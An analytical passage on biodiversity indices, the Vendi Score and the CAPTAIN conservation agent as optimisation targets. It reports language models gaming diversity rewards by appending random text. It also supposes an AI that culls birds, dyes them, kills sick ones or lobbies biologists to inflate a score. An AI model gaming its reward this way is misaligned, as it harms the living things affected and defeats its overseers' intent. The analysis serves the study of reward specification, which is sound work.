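| Medium and either neighbour | 0.56 each | 1.11 |
| Short and long | 0.71 each | 1.43 |
| All three | 1.67 for each end, −1.67 for medium | Not a candidate |

The equations for all three kinds have a solution only if the medium-beaked finches have a negative weight. A population can't be negative, so the AI does best by keeping none of them. A medium-beaked finch is fairly similar to every other bird on the island, so including it raises the average similarity.

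In a symmetrical case like this one, the maximiser drops the middle kind if its similarity to each neighbour is greater than the average of 1 and the similarity between the two ends. Here the middle kind's similarity to each neighbour is 0.8 and the average is 0.7, so the maximiser drops it. If the ends had a similarity of 0.64 instead, the average would be 0.82 and the middle kind would keep about 9 per cent of the birds. The formula e^(−distance) would give the ends that similarity, because it multiplies similarities along a line and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Whether the maximiser keeps the medium-beaked finches can therefore depend on which formula is used to turn the same beak measurements into similarities.

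At infinite order, the death of the last medium-beaked finch causes a jump in the index, because the index is 1 divided by the ordinariness of the most ordinary kind present. While a single medium-beaked finch survives among many others, its kind has an ordinariness of about 0.8, which holds the index at about 1.25. When that bird dies, the index jumps to 1.43. Leinster gives a more extreme example, in which the middle kind has a similarity of 1 to each end kind and the end kinds have a similarity of 0 to each other. The index stays at 1 as long as any member of the middle kind remains. If the two end kinds are equally numerous, it rises to 2 when the last one is gone.

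Leinster and Meckes identify conditions that rule out such eliminations. One is that the similarities come from an ultrametric tree like the island's, where all the tips are the same distance from the root and no kind can be halfway between two others. If, in addition, no two kinds are completely similar, the maximiser is unique, is quick to compute and keeps every kind, which is why the island's maximiser keeps the brown finch.

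Another sufficient condition is that each kind's similarities to all the others add up to less than 1. This is easy to meet with three kinds but hard with many. With 1,000 kinds, the average similarity between different kinds would have to be below about 0.001, and the index would behave almost like a Hill number.

Leinster and Meckes argue that diversity can reasonably rise when a species disappears, though they recognise that this may sound shocking. They imagine a forest with one species of oak and ten of pine, all equally common. Adding an eleventh pine species, with all twelve species again equally common, makes the forest even more dominated by pines, so it is natural to say that diversity falls. Removing that species reverses the change, so diversity rises.

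The example is persuasive about that forest, but it doesn't show that the most diverse forest would lack a pine species. Suppose that any two pine species have a similarity of 0.9 and that oaks and pines have nothing in common. Removing the eleventh pine species raises order-2 diversity from 1.30 to 1.32. Keeping all eleven but thinning them evenly, until pines make up about half of the forest, raises it to 2.10. The medium-beaked finches are a harder case, because removing them gives higher diversity than keeping them in any number.

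Their other argument applies to both cases. They say that someone who feels that maximising diversity should never require an extinction is assuming that the distinctions between species are very valuable, and should build that assumption into the matrix by choosing low similarities. This is fair, since the index only reflects the similarities it is given. But the designer must then decide, for every pair of species, how much it would matter to lose one and keep the other.

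### A maximum as a conservation benchmark

Conservation planners may soon have a reason to calculate such maxima. Eguchi (2026), in *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity*, proposes comparing the species at a site with the mix that would maximise Rao's quadratic entropy, given what the site can support. Planners could use the difference to measure how much diversity the site is missing. Eguchi stresses that the benchmark is mathematical and that neither nature nor management need reach it. But he also suggests designing restoration projects to reduce a version of this gap, which would make the benchmark a target.

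One of his examples shows what that target might leave out. Four species have values of 0, 1, 1 and ½ for a single trait, and the difference between two species is the squared gap between their values. The observed shares are 30, 20, 20 and 30 per cent. At the maximum, the first species has 45 per cent, the two with a value of 1 share 55 per cent, and the intermediate species falls from 30 per cent to none. With squared gaps, Rao's entropy is twice the variance of the trait, and individuals at the extremes contribute most to a variance.

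Since the second and third species are identical, any division of the 55 per cent between them gives the same maximum. Eguchi then added tiny random errors to the trait values. In 300 runs at the lowest error level, of these two species, the maximiser kept only the second 152 times and only the third 148 times. The errors determined which of the two was eliminated, but the maximum typically changed by only about 0.0001, so someone watching only the index would hardly have noticed. Eguchi built the example to be unstable and says it doesn't show that such jumps are typical.

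To remedy this, he subtracts a penalty for departing from a reference mix of species. The penalty becomes so steep as a species' share nears zero that, in this example, the best mix always contains at least a trace of every species in the reference. The penalty also makes the choice between the near-identical pair much less sensitive to small errors. With errors of 0.001 in opposite directions, the total difference in shares between the two best mixes falls from 1.10 to 0.04 under the strongest penalty he tried.

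As an AI objective, the index with this penalty seems a real improvement on the bare index, although a trace of a species might amount to less than one bird. The penalty also requires someone to choose the reference mix. Eguchi describes this as declaring which mix has no unrealised diversity, so the designer would have to know roughly what a good forest looked like before asking the AI to produce one.

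### Whoever sets the similarities

Leinster lists several ways to fill in the matrix, including genetic similarity, shared traits, shared ancestry and position in a taxonomy. A neural network can also calculate similarities by comparing images or texts. These methods can give different similarities for the same animals, which can reverse a diversity ranking.

Leinster gives counts of six butterfly species from the canopy and understorey of a rainforest in Ecuador. If the species are treated as having nothing in common, the order-2 diversity is 3.68 for the canopy and 3.21 for the understorey. If species in the same genus are given a similarity of 0.5, the canopy falls to 2.43 and the understorey to 2.84. The canopy falls further because nearly three-quarters of its butterflies belong to a single genus. Leinster regards such reversals as useful, since it is interesting to learn that a community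 is diverse in one respect and not in another. But an AI that maximised this diversity and could save only one layer would switch its choice from the canopy to the understorey when the similarities changed.

Using the Hill numbers instead would still mean choosing a similarity matrix. Leinster points out that they set the similarity between every pair of different species to 0, which is as much an assumption as any other choice.

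He also offers a way to interpret a similarity value. If someone judges that a community with equal numbers of two kinds effectively contains d kinds, the similarity between them is 2/d − 1. By giving the two finches a similarity of 0.9, the designer has decided that an island with equal numbers of both effectively contains 1.05 kinds of bird. A person who loved brown finches might have said 1.8, which gives a similarity of 0.11.

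Lowering any similarity usually raises the index and never lowers it, so an AI that can influence the matrix can use a new version of the renaming trick. Suppose similarity is the fraction of listed traits on which two kinds agree, and the finches agree on nine traits out of ten. If the AI persuades biologists to add ten traits on which the finches differ, their similarity falls to 0.45. Order-2 diversity then rises from 1.17 to 1.37, even though the birds have not changed. Fixing the matrix in advance would prevent this, but the AI would then have to keep using any mistakes in it.

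The choice of matrix also matters within a species. The island's matrix gives any two grey finches a similarity of 1, so the index treats all 700 as identical. The formula works just as well if each bird is treated as its own kind, and Leinster notes that order-2 diversity can be estimated by comparing random pairs of individuals without classifying them. A biologist might find few duplicates among the 700 when comparing their songs and habits, but find that almost all are duplicates when comparing a short stretch of DNA.

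## The Vendi Score and learned similarity: AI systems rewarded for variety

Researchers already train AI systems to raise measures of diversity. The systems are modest, such as simulated robots that learn several ways to move and language models that learn to give different answers to the same question. One index they use is the Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) proposed. Like Leinster and Cobbold's indices, it starts from a matrix of similarities. In machine learning, a neural network often computes these similarities, so no person has judged any of them.

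### From a similarity matrix to a score

The calculation takes a sample of n items, which could be birds, pictures or answers, and has four steps.

1. Fill in an n-by-n matrix K with the similarity of every pair of items. Each item has a similarity of 1 to itself.
2. Divide every entry by n.
3. Find the n eigenvalues of the result, which add up to 1.
4. Treat the eigenvalues as if they were shares, take their Shannon entropy and exponentiate it.

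VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Each eigenvalue λᵢ measures how much of the sample lies along one independent direction. If all the items resemble one another, nearly all of the sample lies along a single direction, so one eigenvalue is close to 1. Friedman and Dieng also require the similarity function to be positive semidefinite, which guarantees that no eigenvalue is negative.

For two items with a similarity of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05 and the score is 1.22, so the pair counts as slightly more than one item. Leinster and Cobbold's index gives 1.05 for the same pair. For n copies of one item, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0 and the score is 1. For n items with nothing in common, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n, which is the maximum.

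The score treats combinations of traits differently from the ecological indices. Suppose two birds have a similarity of 1 if they share both colour and song, 0.5 if they share only one, and 0 if they share neither. A group of two red birds that trill and two blue birds that whistle scores 2. A group with one bird of each combination scores 2.83, although both groups have the same average similarity and a value of 2 on Leinster and Cobbold's index. Friedman and Dieng count this sensitivity as a strength. An AI given the score as its objective would be rewarded for breeding red birds that whistle, whether or not anyone wanted them.

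With the same similarities as before, culling every kind to 10 birds still raises the island's score, from 1.57 to 2.95.

Unrelated noise can also get nearly the top score. Suppose similarity is the cosine of the angle between two images' pixel values, with average brightness set to zero. In a set of 100 images of random static with 10,000 pixels each, almost every pair has a similarity within 0.03 of zero, so the set scores about 99.5 out of 100. A hundred photographs of different birds would almost certainly score lower, because birds have a good deal in common.

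Friedman and Dieng recommend using the score alongside a measure of quality, because it is calculated from the sample alone, without comparison to good examples. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023), which extends the score to every order q, likewise recommends combining a quality measure with a low-order score for diversity and the infinite-order score for detecting duplicates. Optimising for all three measures would also require a rule for combining them.

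Noise images score highly only if the similarity function rates them as different from one another. A neural network trained on photographs might represent all noise as more or less the same picture, in which case the 100 images would score close to 1. The AI would then have to look for images that the network represents differently.

### Rewarding an agent for different skills

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. *VendiRL* (Lintunen, 2025) uses the Vendi Score as the reward. Its agent has a fixed number of skills, each a way of moving around a simple two-dimensional space, and it keeps a record of the latest path each skill produced. The agent picks a skill at random and follows it for a set number of steps. After each step it recalculates the similarities between that skill's path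 and the others, and its reward is the Vendi Score of the whole set of paths.

Lintunen first tested the score as a measure of variety. He defined the similarity of two skills as the overlap between the regions they covered. Eight untrained skills, which moved at random and covered much the same regions, scored 2.646. Eight skills trained by an older method, which rewards skills for being easy to tell apart, scored 7.617 out of a possible 8.

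He then trained agents on the Vendi Score alone, using three different similarity functions. The agents learned three different kinds of behaviour.

| What the function compares | What the skills learned to do | What can vary without counting as a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the average position | Head off at different angles from the origin | Distance from the origin |
| Distance between average positions | Push away from one another | The shape of a path around the same average position |
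| How widely each path spreads | Cover areas of different sizes | Where the area is |

The last column follows from the formulas. Under the third function, for example, two skills that explore equally large areas in opposite corners count as identical. Lintunen presents the freedom to choose the function as the main attraction, because a user can specify any form of diversity and even combine several. The choice of function therefore determines what the agent learns much more than the formula for the score does.

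Even when the similarity function is fixed, it can be hard to predict which solution an agent will reach, because many functions have several quite different best solutions, as Lintunen acknowledges. The first function shows how this can happen. If similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions in a plane, the matrix has at most two non-zero eigenvalues, so the score can't exceed 2 however many skills there are. Eight directions spread evenly around a circle reach 2, and so do eight skills in two tight bunches, four heading north and four heading east.

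The experiments were a proof of concept, and Lintunen did not test whether the skills would help with any later task. He warns that older methods can produce "trivially diverse" skills, which neither look different in the environment nor help with later tasks, and says that VendiRL does not fully solve this problem. The risk grows with the number of features the agent can observe, because a skill can easily be distinguishable from all the others in a space with many dimensions, which is much the same reason that static scores well.

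### Multiplying variety by quality

One way to rule out static is to make quality part of the score. Nguyen and Dieng (2024) did so in *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design*. Their version is:

qVS = mean quality × VS

If every item in the sample is worthless, the mean quality is 0 and so is the score.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025) used both versions in *AutoQD* to compare six methods of finding varied ways for simulated robots to move. They used the scores to grade the methods, not to train the robots. In one task, a two-legged cheetah has to run forwards. Their own method, AutoQD, had the second-highest Vendi Score, at 5.29, but they saw that many of its cheetahs were sliding along using subtle joint movements. These gaits were new and varied, but slow. Multiplying by quality dropped AutoQD to fifth place, with a score of 1.35, behind a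 method with a Vendi Score of only 3.44. Each figure averages only three runs and the margins of error are wide, but the quality weighting changed AutoQD's ranking in the right direction.

The quality-weighted score is less safe as a target because it uses the mean quality of the whole sample, so if a few items are good, many bad ones can still raise the score by adding variety. Suppose a language model has produced ten identical, perfect answers, each with a quality of 1. Their Vendi Score is 1, and so is their quality-weighted score. The model then adds ten pieces of nonsense, each with a quality of 0 and nothing in common with any other answer. Mean quality falls to 0.5, but the Vendi Score rises to 6.32, so the quality-weighted score more than triples, to 3.16. With 90 pieces of nonsense it reaches 7.94, and as their number grows it approaches 10, the score for ten perfect and completely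 different answers. Each new answer would raise the score more if it were also good, but nonsense is much easier to produce.

The result also depends on where the quality scale starts. Qualities can't be negative in this score, so Hedayatian and Nikolaidis added a constant to each robot's result before rescaling it. Adding a constant can reverse a ranking. A varied group with a mean quality of 0.2 and a Vendi Score of 5 gets 1.0, while a more uniform group with a mean quality of 0.5 and a Vendi Score of 3 gets 1.5. If 0.5 is added to every member's quality, the varied group gets 3.5 and the uniform group 3.0. With birds, someone would have to decide how bad a life must be for its quality to be zero.

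Averaging also doesn't protect the birds themselves. If quality means health, an AI can raise the average by killing the sick birds, as long as enough healthy ones remain to maintain variety.

*Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) proposes a different way to combine quality and variety, which avoids some of these faults. It describes each solution as a lamp, whose position depends on how the solution behaves and whose brightness depends on how good it is. Each point in the space is as bright as the light from whichever lamp lights it most, and the score is the total brightness over the whole space. Nonsense with a quality of 0 gives no light, so it adds nothing to the score. Adding a lamp never lowers the total, so an AI would have no reason to remove one. But a second lamp of the same brightness in the same place adds nothing either, so one good example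 of each sort is enough, as it was for Faith's index.

Since that total is hard to calculate, their training method approximates it by adding up the solutions' qualities and subtracting a penalty for each pair of similar solutions. One perfect solution scores 1, and two copies of it score 2 − 1 = 1. Three copies form three pairs and score 3 − 3 = 0, so extra copies can lower the approximate score even though they don't change the original total. This does little harm in their experiments, where the number of solutions is fixed and the algorithm can only move them apart. An AI that could also delete solutions would have a reason to delete the copies.

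In their results, which method scored higher depended on the measure. On a task of rebuilding a picture from coloured circles, their method had a Vendi Score of 5.49, compared with 3.93 for the strongest rival. The rival was slightly ahead on coverage, the percentage of cells in a grid of behaviours that contain at least one solution. It found many more solutions, but they were crowded into a smaller region. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis also varied the range of the similarity penalty and found that increasing diversity lowered quality.

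### When more variety stops helping

People often want variety because they expect it to be useful later, and one experiment compared the Vendi Score with that later usefulness. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) had a small language model write correct solutions to about 7,100 school maths problems in up to 64 styles, such as working backwards or breaking a problem into parts. They trained copies of the model on different numbers of styles, then gave every copy the same reinforcement learning. The last column of the table shows the share of harder problems each copy solved at least once in 64 attempts, averaged over six sets of problems.

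| Styles per problem | Vendi Score of the solutions | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (reinforcement learning only) | – | 44.22 |
| 2 | 1.99 | 43.04 |
| 4 | 3.87 | 43.97 |
| 8 | 7.44 | 44.09 |
| 16 | 13.81 | 48.09 |
| 32 | 24.16 | 45.21 |
| 64 | 40.56 | 47.62 |

The Vendi Score rises in every row, but the results don't always improve. Training on two, four or eight styles was slightly worse than skipping this stage. The best result came with 16 styles, and using 32 lost most of the gain. RRV and colleagues note that the best models still tended to have high Vendi Scores. They suspect that 16 did well because the reinforcement learning compared 16 attempts at a time, enough to include most of the styles. A second model, which made eight attempts at a time, mostly did best with eight styles. If they are right, the most useful amount of variety depended on a setting that the Vendi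 Score doesn't take into account.

The similarity measure may also have inflated the score. RRV and colleagues compared solutions using a text-embedding model, a neural network that turns a passage into a list of numbers. Solutions to the same problem have a lot in common, so they subtracted the average of each problem's embeddings and compared the remainders using cosine similarity. Cosine similarity depends only on the direction of the remainders, not their size, so a small difference in wording can count as much as a different method. This might help explain why two styles scored 1.99 out of a possible 2.

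Variety did help in a fairer comparison, which held the amount of training data fixed. Training on 463 problems with 16 solutions each produced results about 7 per cent better, in relative terms, than training on 7,408 problems with one solution each. But when RRV and colleagues used solutions with wrong answers in the same styles, adding styles did not help, and the models did worse on all six sets of problems than with reinforcement learning alone.

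### Language models that exploited the measure

In that study the Vendi Score only described the training data, so the model was not rewarded for inflating it. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) rewarded language models directly for diversity, and the models exploited the measure in two ways.

In the first case, they asked a model to recommend a city to visit. After training on quality alone, it tended to name the same city repeatedly. They then added a reward for the average distance between the embeddings of its answers. Two cities came to dominate, because two groups of answers far apart are enough to make the average distance large.

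Chen and colleagues replaced the average with the determinant of the similarity matrix, which measures the volume the embeddings span. For two items with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², so it is 0.19 at a similarity of 0.9 and 0 for exact copies. Two tight groups of answers span almost no volume, however far apart they are. With this reward, the model recommended the widest range of cities. The trick would also fail with the Vendi Score if the two groups had nothing in common, because the score would count them as two items.

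The second exploit appeared in maths problems, when the quality part of the reward checked only whether the final answer was correct. The model learned to give the correct answer and then add random text, which made its responses look different from one another. Chen and colleagues tried a fix that used similarity to the prompt, but the model exploited that as well. They stopped it by using a reward model, a second neural network that grades responses, to score the whole response instead of just the answer.

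*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) uses similar safeguards. It caps the diversity reward and gives it only for correct solutions, and reports that this worked. A correctness check alone would not have caught the random text, because those answers were correct, but the cap would have limited how much the model could gain from it.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) warns that a model trained only for diversity can exploit the reward by giving irrelevant, malformed or needlessly wordy answers. Its method rewards diversity only when an answer passes a quality threshold that varies with the prompt. It also subtracts points for excessive length, the wrong language and faulty formatting. *GARDO* (2025) applies the same principle to image generators, so a bad picture gets no extra reward for being unusual.

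A threshold for each item is a clear improvement on multiplying by the mean. In the example of the ten perfect answers, nonsense would earn no diversity reward, however much of it the model produced. But the threshold is only as reliable as the quality grader, which is often another neural network. The list of penalties also covers only the tricks that researchers have already thought of. They can add to it after each training run, but this would be harder with an AI that managed a forest, where a new trick might destroy something irreplaceable.

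### Simulated creatures that look different

Artificial life studies lifelike behaviour in computer simulations. One program, Lenia, produces soft-edged shapes that can move and keep their form, and another, Boids, imitates flocking birds. Finding settings that produce anything interesting used to take a lot of manual trial and error. In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Kumar and colleagues (2024) judged simulations with a neural network that had learned to relate images to text. Their system, ASAL, can search for a simulation that matches a description, one that keeps producing something new as it runs, or a set of simulations that differ from one another.

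In the search for a varied set, the network converts pictures from each simulation into an embedding, and ASAL looks for simulations whose embeddings lie far apart. One way to write such an objective is to make this average as small as possible:

(1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the embeddings of simulations i and j, where j can be any simulation other than i. Each term is therefore a simulation's similarity to its nearest neighbour. The trick with the two cities would fail, because a simulation with an exact copy has a similarity of 1 to its nearest neighbour.

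Kumar and colleagues report that ASAL worked across five types of simulation and found forms in Lenia and Boids that nobody had seen before. It also found new rules for cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to their neighbours. Automata following these rules stay as open-ended as Conway's Game of Life. These discoveries show that a learned measure of difference can be useful to people who look at the results and keep what interests them.

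*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) later added a second model, Gemma-3, which proposes a new target for the simulation to evolve towards. ASAL then searches for Lenia settings that produce the target, using another network to check whether it has appeared, and the cycle repeats.

In a search of this kind, two pictures count as different if the network gives them different embeddings. CLIP, one of the networks ASAL can use, learned from images paired with captions, so it is probably best at distinguishing things that people mention in captions. Two creatures that look alike would count as nearly the same even if they followed entirely different rules. A change of colour could count for more than a change in how a creature moves or repairs itself. Changes to an image that people can't see can also greatly alter a neural network's output, and an optimiser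 searching for large differences is likely to find some of these changes.

Using the same network to score quality doesn't solve this. In another test, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis searched an image generator for pictures of the actor Tom Cruise that varied in age and hair length. Their method's quality-weighted Vendi Score was 177, against 140 for the best competing method. But CLIP scored both how well each picture matched the actor's name and how old he looked in it, so a picture that CLIP scored wrongly could gain on both measures. Someone would have to look at the pictures to check whether this happened.

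The same weakness would affect an AI that monitored the island with cameras. Suppose the network gives every pair of grey finches a similarity of 1, so that a flock of them has a Vendi Score of 1. If the AI dyes half the flock red and the network gives red and grey finches a similarity of 0.5, the score rises to 1.75. Retraining the network to ignore dye would fix that case, but the AI could then look for another feature that is as easy to change.

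ASAL itself can't cheat very freely, because it can only adjust the settings of a simulation, and whatever it finds has to run. The objective imposes no such limit. An AI that could also edit the video would have no need to run a simulation at all, and could fill the set with drawings of creatures that never existed even as simulations. (Whether simulated beings could replace living ones is a separate question, which matters for Elon Musk's proposal that a curious AI would keep humans because they are interesting.)

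## CAPTAIN: a conservation agent trained on biodiversity targets

*Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence* (Silvestro, Goria et al., 2022) describes CAPTAIN (Conservation Area Prioritization Through Artificial Intelligence), a reinforcement learning system that decides which areas to protect when money is limited. The agent is trained in a simulation but can also make choices about real land. The researchers trained the same kind of agent towards several targets, so their experiments show directly how the choice of metric changes what the agent protects.

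### How the agent learns

CAPTAIN simulates a region, such as an island, a country or a coral reef, as a grid of cells. Each cell holds individuals of various species. Individuals die, others replace them, and species spread into neighbouring cells. Human disturbance, such as logging or trawling, raises death rates and lowers the number of individuals a cell can support, and it harms some species more than others. The climate also warms, which favours species that tolerate heat.

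The agent acts by protecting blocks of 5 by 5 cells. Protection immediately cuts disturbance in the block to a low level and keeps it there, with less benefit near the edges. It doesn't stop the climate from changing. Each block has a price, which the agent pays from a fixed budget. In most experiments it can protect one block per time step, if it can afford one.

Before each choice, the agent receives a short description of every block, including how many of its species are not yet in any protected block, how many rare species it contains, and its price relative to the remaining budget. A small neural network turns these descriptions into a probability of protecting each block. The descriptions don't include how sensitive each species is to disturbance, since biologists seldom know this, but the agent can learn something about sensitivity from changes in population sizes if surveys are frequent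 enough.

The reward is the total value of the species that survive:

R = Σ vₛ

Here vₛ is the value assigned to species s, and the sum runs over all surviving species. If all the values are equal, the reward is proportional to the number of survivors. *We built an AI tool to help set priorities for conservation* (Silvestro, 2024) compares this to a video game in which the player earns a reward for each species saved and has to play many times to learn. In each round of training, the program makes small random changes to the network, runs a whole simulation with each altered version, and shifts the network towards the changes that earned more.

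### Random choice, species richness and Marxan

Silvestro and colleagues tested the trained agents on 250 simulations. With a complete survey at every step, the agent that counted survivors lost about 26 per cent fewer species than random choice, and it did better than random in 97.2 per cent of the simulations. The paper's text describes figures like the 26 per cent as extra species protected, but its charts present them as reductions in loss. When the surveys recorded only which species were present, with the sort of errors amateur observers make, the reduction was 24.9 per cent. With a single complete survey at the start, it was 20 per cent.

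Protecting the blocks with the most species instead can mean paying for the same species twice. Suppose three equally expensive sites are for sale on the island, and there is money for two. Two of the sites each have owls and both kinds of finch, while the third has only kiwis. Buying the two sites with the most species protects three kinds of bird, but buying one of them and the kiwi site protects all four.

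The trained agent learned to consider more than the number of species in each block. In one simulation that Silvestro and colleagues examined closely, the ten blocks it protected were not simply the ten richest, and together they contained 447 species, more than any of 10,000 random selections. Only 421 species survived to the end, because the changing climate killed off some that had protected habitat.

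The usual software for such decisions is Marxan, which normally looks for the cheapest set of areas that meets a fixed goal, such as covering a tenth of every species' range. Silvestro and colleagues set it up to work within CAPTAIN's budget. When both programs chose all their areas at once, CAPTAIN did better in 64 per cent of simulations and prevented 9.2 per cent more species loss on average. When both added one area at a time, and CAPTAIN's agent had complete surveys at every step, it did better in 77.2 per cent of simulations and reduced losses by 18.5 per cent. These comparisons favour CAPTAIN somewhat, because its agent was trained in simulated worlds with the same rules as the test and Marxan was not.

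Silvestro and colleagues also tested CAPTAIN outside the simulator, using data on 1,517 tree species found only in Madagascar. The data divided the country into 22,394 squares, each 5 km across. The goal was to protect at least a tenth of every species' range, with a budget for at most a tenth of the squares. The range maps showed where each species could live, so the researchers made 50 versions of the data in which species were randomly missing from disturbed squares. An agent trained only in simulation met the goal for every species in 68 per cent of the versions, while Marxan did so in at most 2 per cent. The median share of a species' range inside the chosen squares was 22 per cent with CAPTAIN and 14 per cent with Marxan.

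It is mildly reassuring that the agent's priorities in Madagascar included part of the Sava region, where a national park already exists. But the test measured how much of each tree species' range a plan covered, and nobody knows whether more trees would survive under it.

### What each target gave up

Silvestro and colleagues then trained agents with the same powers in the same world on two other targets. One was the economic value of the surviving species, such as the price of their timber, and the other was the amount of protected area.

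| Target | Species lost, if random choice loses 100 | What the agent gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Number of species | 74 | Mostly species with small ranges and populations and limited resilience |
| Economic value | 89 | Species with little commercial value |
| Protected area | 114 | Species, economic value and phylogenetic diversity, all worse than random |

The agent trained on economic value reliably limited the loss of that value, but it protected a few very valuable species and let more of the others die out. The agent trained on area protected 27.6 per cent more cells than random choice by buying the cheapest ones. If the price rises with disturbance, as it can in CAPTAIN, the cheapest cells are the least disturbed and so need protection least.

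Results for species varied so much between simulations that neither of these two agents showed a statistically significant difference from random choice. The evidence that the area target is worse than random choice is therefore weak, but both agents lost far more species on average than the agent trained to save species. In a University of Gothenburg statement, Silvestro warned that protecting either the richest areas or the most land on a limited budget causes preventable losses.

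Governments have adopted an area target of this kind in Target 3 of the Kunming-Montreal framework, which is to protect 30 per cent of the world's land, inland waters and seas by 2030. Under the target, protected areas are also meant to represent different ecosystems and be governed fairly, but the percentage is the easiest part to count. Silvestro and colleagues point out that emphasising quantity could encourage governments to protect places nobody wanted to log or mine.

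The researchers did not train an agent on phylogenetic diversity, the total branch length that the surviving species keep on the evolutionary tree. They only measured how much of it each agent preserved. The agents trained on the economic and area targets both preserved less of it than the agent trained on the species target, but this does not show what an agent would give up if phylogenetic diversity were its goal.

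On the island, an agent with that goal would save the kiwis before the two species of finch. An agent that counts species would save the finches first, because that keeps two species instead of one.

CAPTAIN's reward could approximate the second agent's by setting each species' value to its evolutionary distinctiveness. With the scores from the original EDGE method, the kiwis would still score higher, but only by 100 to 96.7. Fixed scores also don't change when a species' relatives go extinct. Losing just the brown finch would reduce the agent's reward by 48.3, although the island's phylogenetic diversity would fall by only 10.

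### Rewards with more than one part

Counting survivors gives an agent no extra reward for saving the species in most danger. A later version of CAPTAIN, which chooses land to restore instead of land to protect, gives those species more weight. Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2026), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity*, combined three rewards:

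R = w_C × carbon + w_X × biodiversity + w_ε × budget

The carbon part of the reward measures how much the landscape has regained of the carbon it lost to human disturbance, and the budget part falls as costs rise. The biodiversity part multiplies the share of each species' population that lives in restored cells by a weight that runs from 1 for Least Concern to 64 for Critically Endangered. Restoring the habitat of 30 per cent of a Critically Endangered population adds 0.159 to the reward, compared with 0.0025 for a species of Least Concern.

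Silvestro and colleagues trained five agents, which differed in how they divided half of the total weight between carbon and biodiversity. Even a low or moderate weight on biodiversity greatly improved the prospects of threatened species, while the landscape captured only slightly less carbon. This result is more encouraging than the one for protected area. Two targets that conflict at their extremes can still be fairly compatible, but the agent's reward has to include both.

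The biodiversity formula uses the share of a species' current population that lives in restored cells, so the species' contribution to the reward can rise when animals elsewhere die. Suppose 3 of the island's 10 kiwis live in restored cells. The share is 0.3, and kiwis contribute 0.159 to the reward. If the other 7 die, the share becomes 1 and the contribution rises to 0.529. The model also raises a species' risk category when its range shrinks, but this has no effect if kiwis are already in the highest category. The agent can't kill kiwis, but it does decide which cells to leave unrestored. Dividing by the original population would fix the fault.

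Other projects have changed what the agent measures. *Future-proofing agrobiodiversity* (Bütikofer, Silvestro and colleagues, 2026) applied CAPTAIN to the wild relatives of European crops, which plant breeders may need as the climate changes. A population from a dry hillside may have useful traits that other populations of the species lack, so the study added a measure of how much of each species' range of environments a plan protects. It also accounted for shifts in where the plants can live.

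For 186 species, these additions substantially changed the priorities compared with a plan based only on current ranges. The number of unprotected species fell by 64 per cent, and the number with less than half of their environments protected fell from 35 to 10. Part of this improvement is to be expected, because the new plan included goals that the old one lacked, but the results still show how much variety within species a plan based only on current ranges can miss.

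*Identifying valuable forest habitats for conservation in north-western Germany* (Horn, Silvestro and colleagues, 2026) used the habitats of ten bird species to select 30 per cent of the forest sites in North Rhine-Westphalia. Accounting for the income that owners would forgo made little difference to the most endangered birds. A second abstract, *Integrating Open-Source Data and Advanced Machine Learning for Forest Conservation Prioritisation* (Horn, Silvestro and colleagues, 2026), describes the aim as finding forest that keeps a high ecological value as conditions change. Ten bird species are a narrow measure of ecological value, because the agent can't distinguish a wood with many rare beetles from one with few if both suit the same birds.

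Agents can score well on the same target and still produce different outcomes. *Beyond Expected Value* (Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on 583 marine species around New Zealand. The model projected that 60 of these would be Critically Endangered without protection. All the trained agents reduced this to 5 or 6. An agent that protected 1,000 cells at a time left 4 species Endangered, while one trained by the same method to protect 50 at a time left none.

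Two of the methods ended with similar numbers of species in every risk category, yet their maps of protected areas differed by 48 per cent. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be chance. But a fishing community's waters could be closed under one map and open under the other, for reasons that have little to do with how many species either plan saves.

### Feedback from local communities

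The first CAPTAIN reward does not account for sacred sites, hunting grounds or whether people will accept a plan. Silvestro, Goria and colleagues propose adding such factors to the reward in *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback*. They note that governments created some early protected areas by forcibly displacing the people who lived there, which was unjust and often turned local people against conservation.

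Under their proposal, the agent first makes a plan from data on species and costs. Local people then respond to it in one of three ways:

- They choose between pairs of alternative plans, and a statistical model estimates how much they value each one.
- They mark places on a map, such as a traditional hunting ground, and the program turns the marks into areas with a higher or lower reward.
- They describe their views in words, which a language model converts into numbers.

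The agent trains again with a reward that includes this feedback, and the cycle can repeat. A parameter α sets how much the feedback counts relative to the original target.

Feedback can therefore correct a fixed metric by supplying information that no map of species contains and by letting people object after they have seen what the metric recommends. The chance to object may be more useful, since few people could list everything they care about before seeing a plan that threatens some of it.

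However, communities rarely agree among themselves. An earlier version of the preprint *Reconciling top-down conservation priorities with bottom-up local needs* (Silvestro, Goria and Antonelli) had no rule for disagreement. The newer version rejects averaging with extra weight for vulnerable groups, because an average can hide a group that loses badly. It instead recommends the plan under which the worst-served group does best.

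Suppose three groups rate plan A at 9, 9 and 0, and plan B at 5 each. Plan A has the higher average, 6 against 5, but the rule selects plan B because B's lowest rating is 5 and A's is 0.

The rule requires a common scale, which choices between pairs of plans don't provide. The third group's choices show only that it prefers B to A by 5 points. Ratings of 10 and 15 would fit those choices just as well as 0 and 5, but the lowest rating would then be 9 for plan A and 5 for plan B, so the rule would choose plan A. Somebody has to decide what counts as being badly served. Groups that know the rule also have a reason to exaggerate their dissatisfaction.

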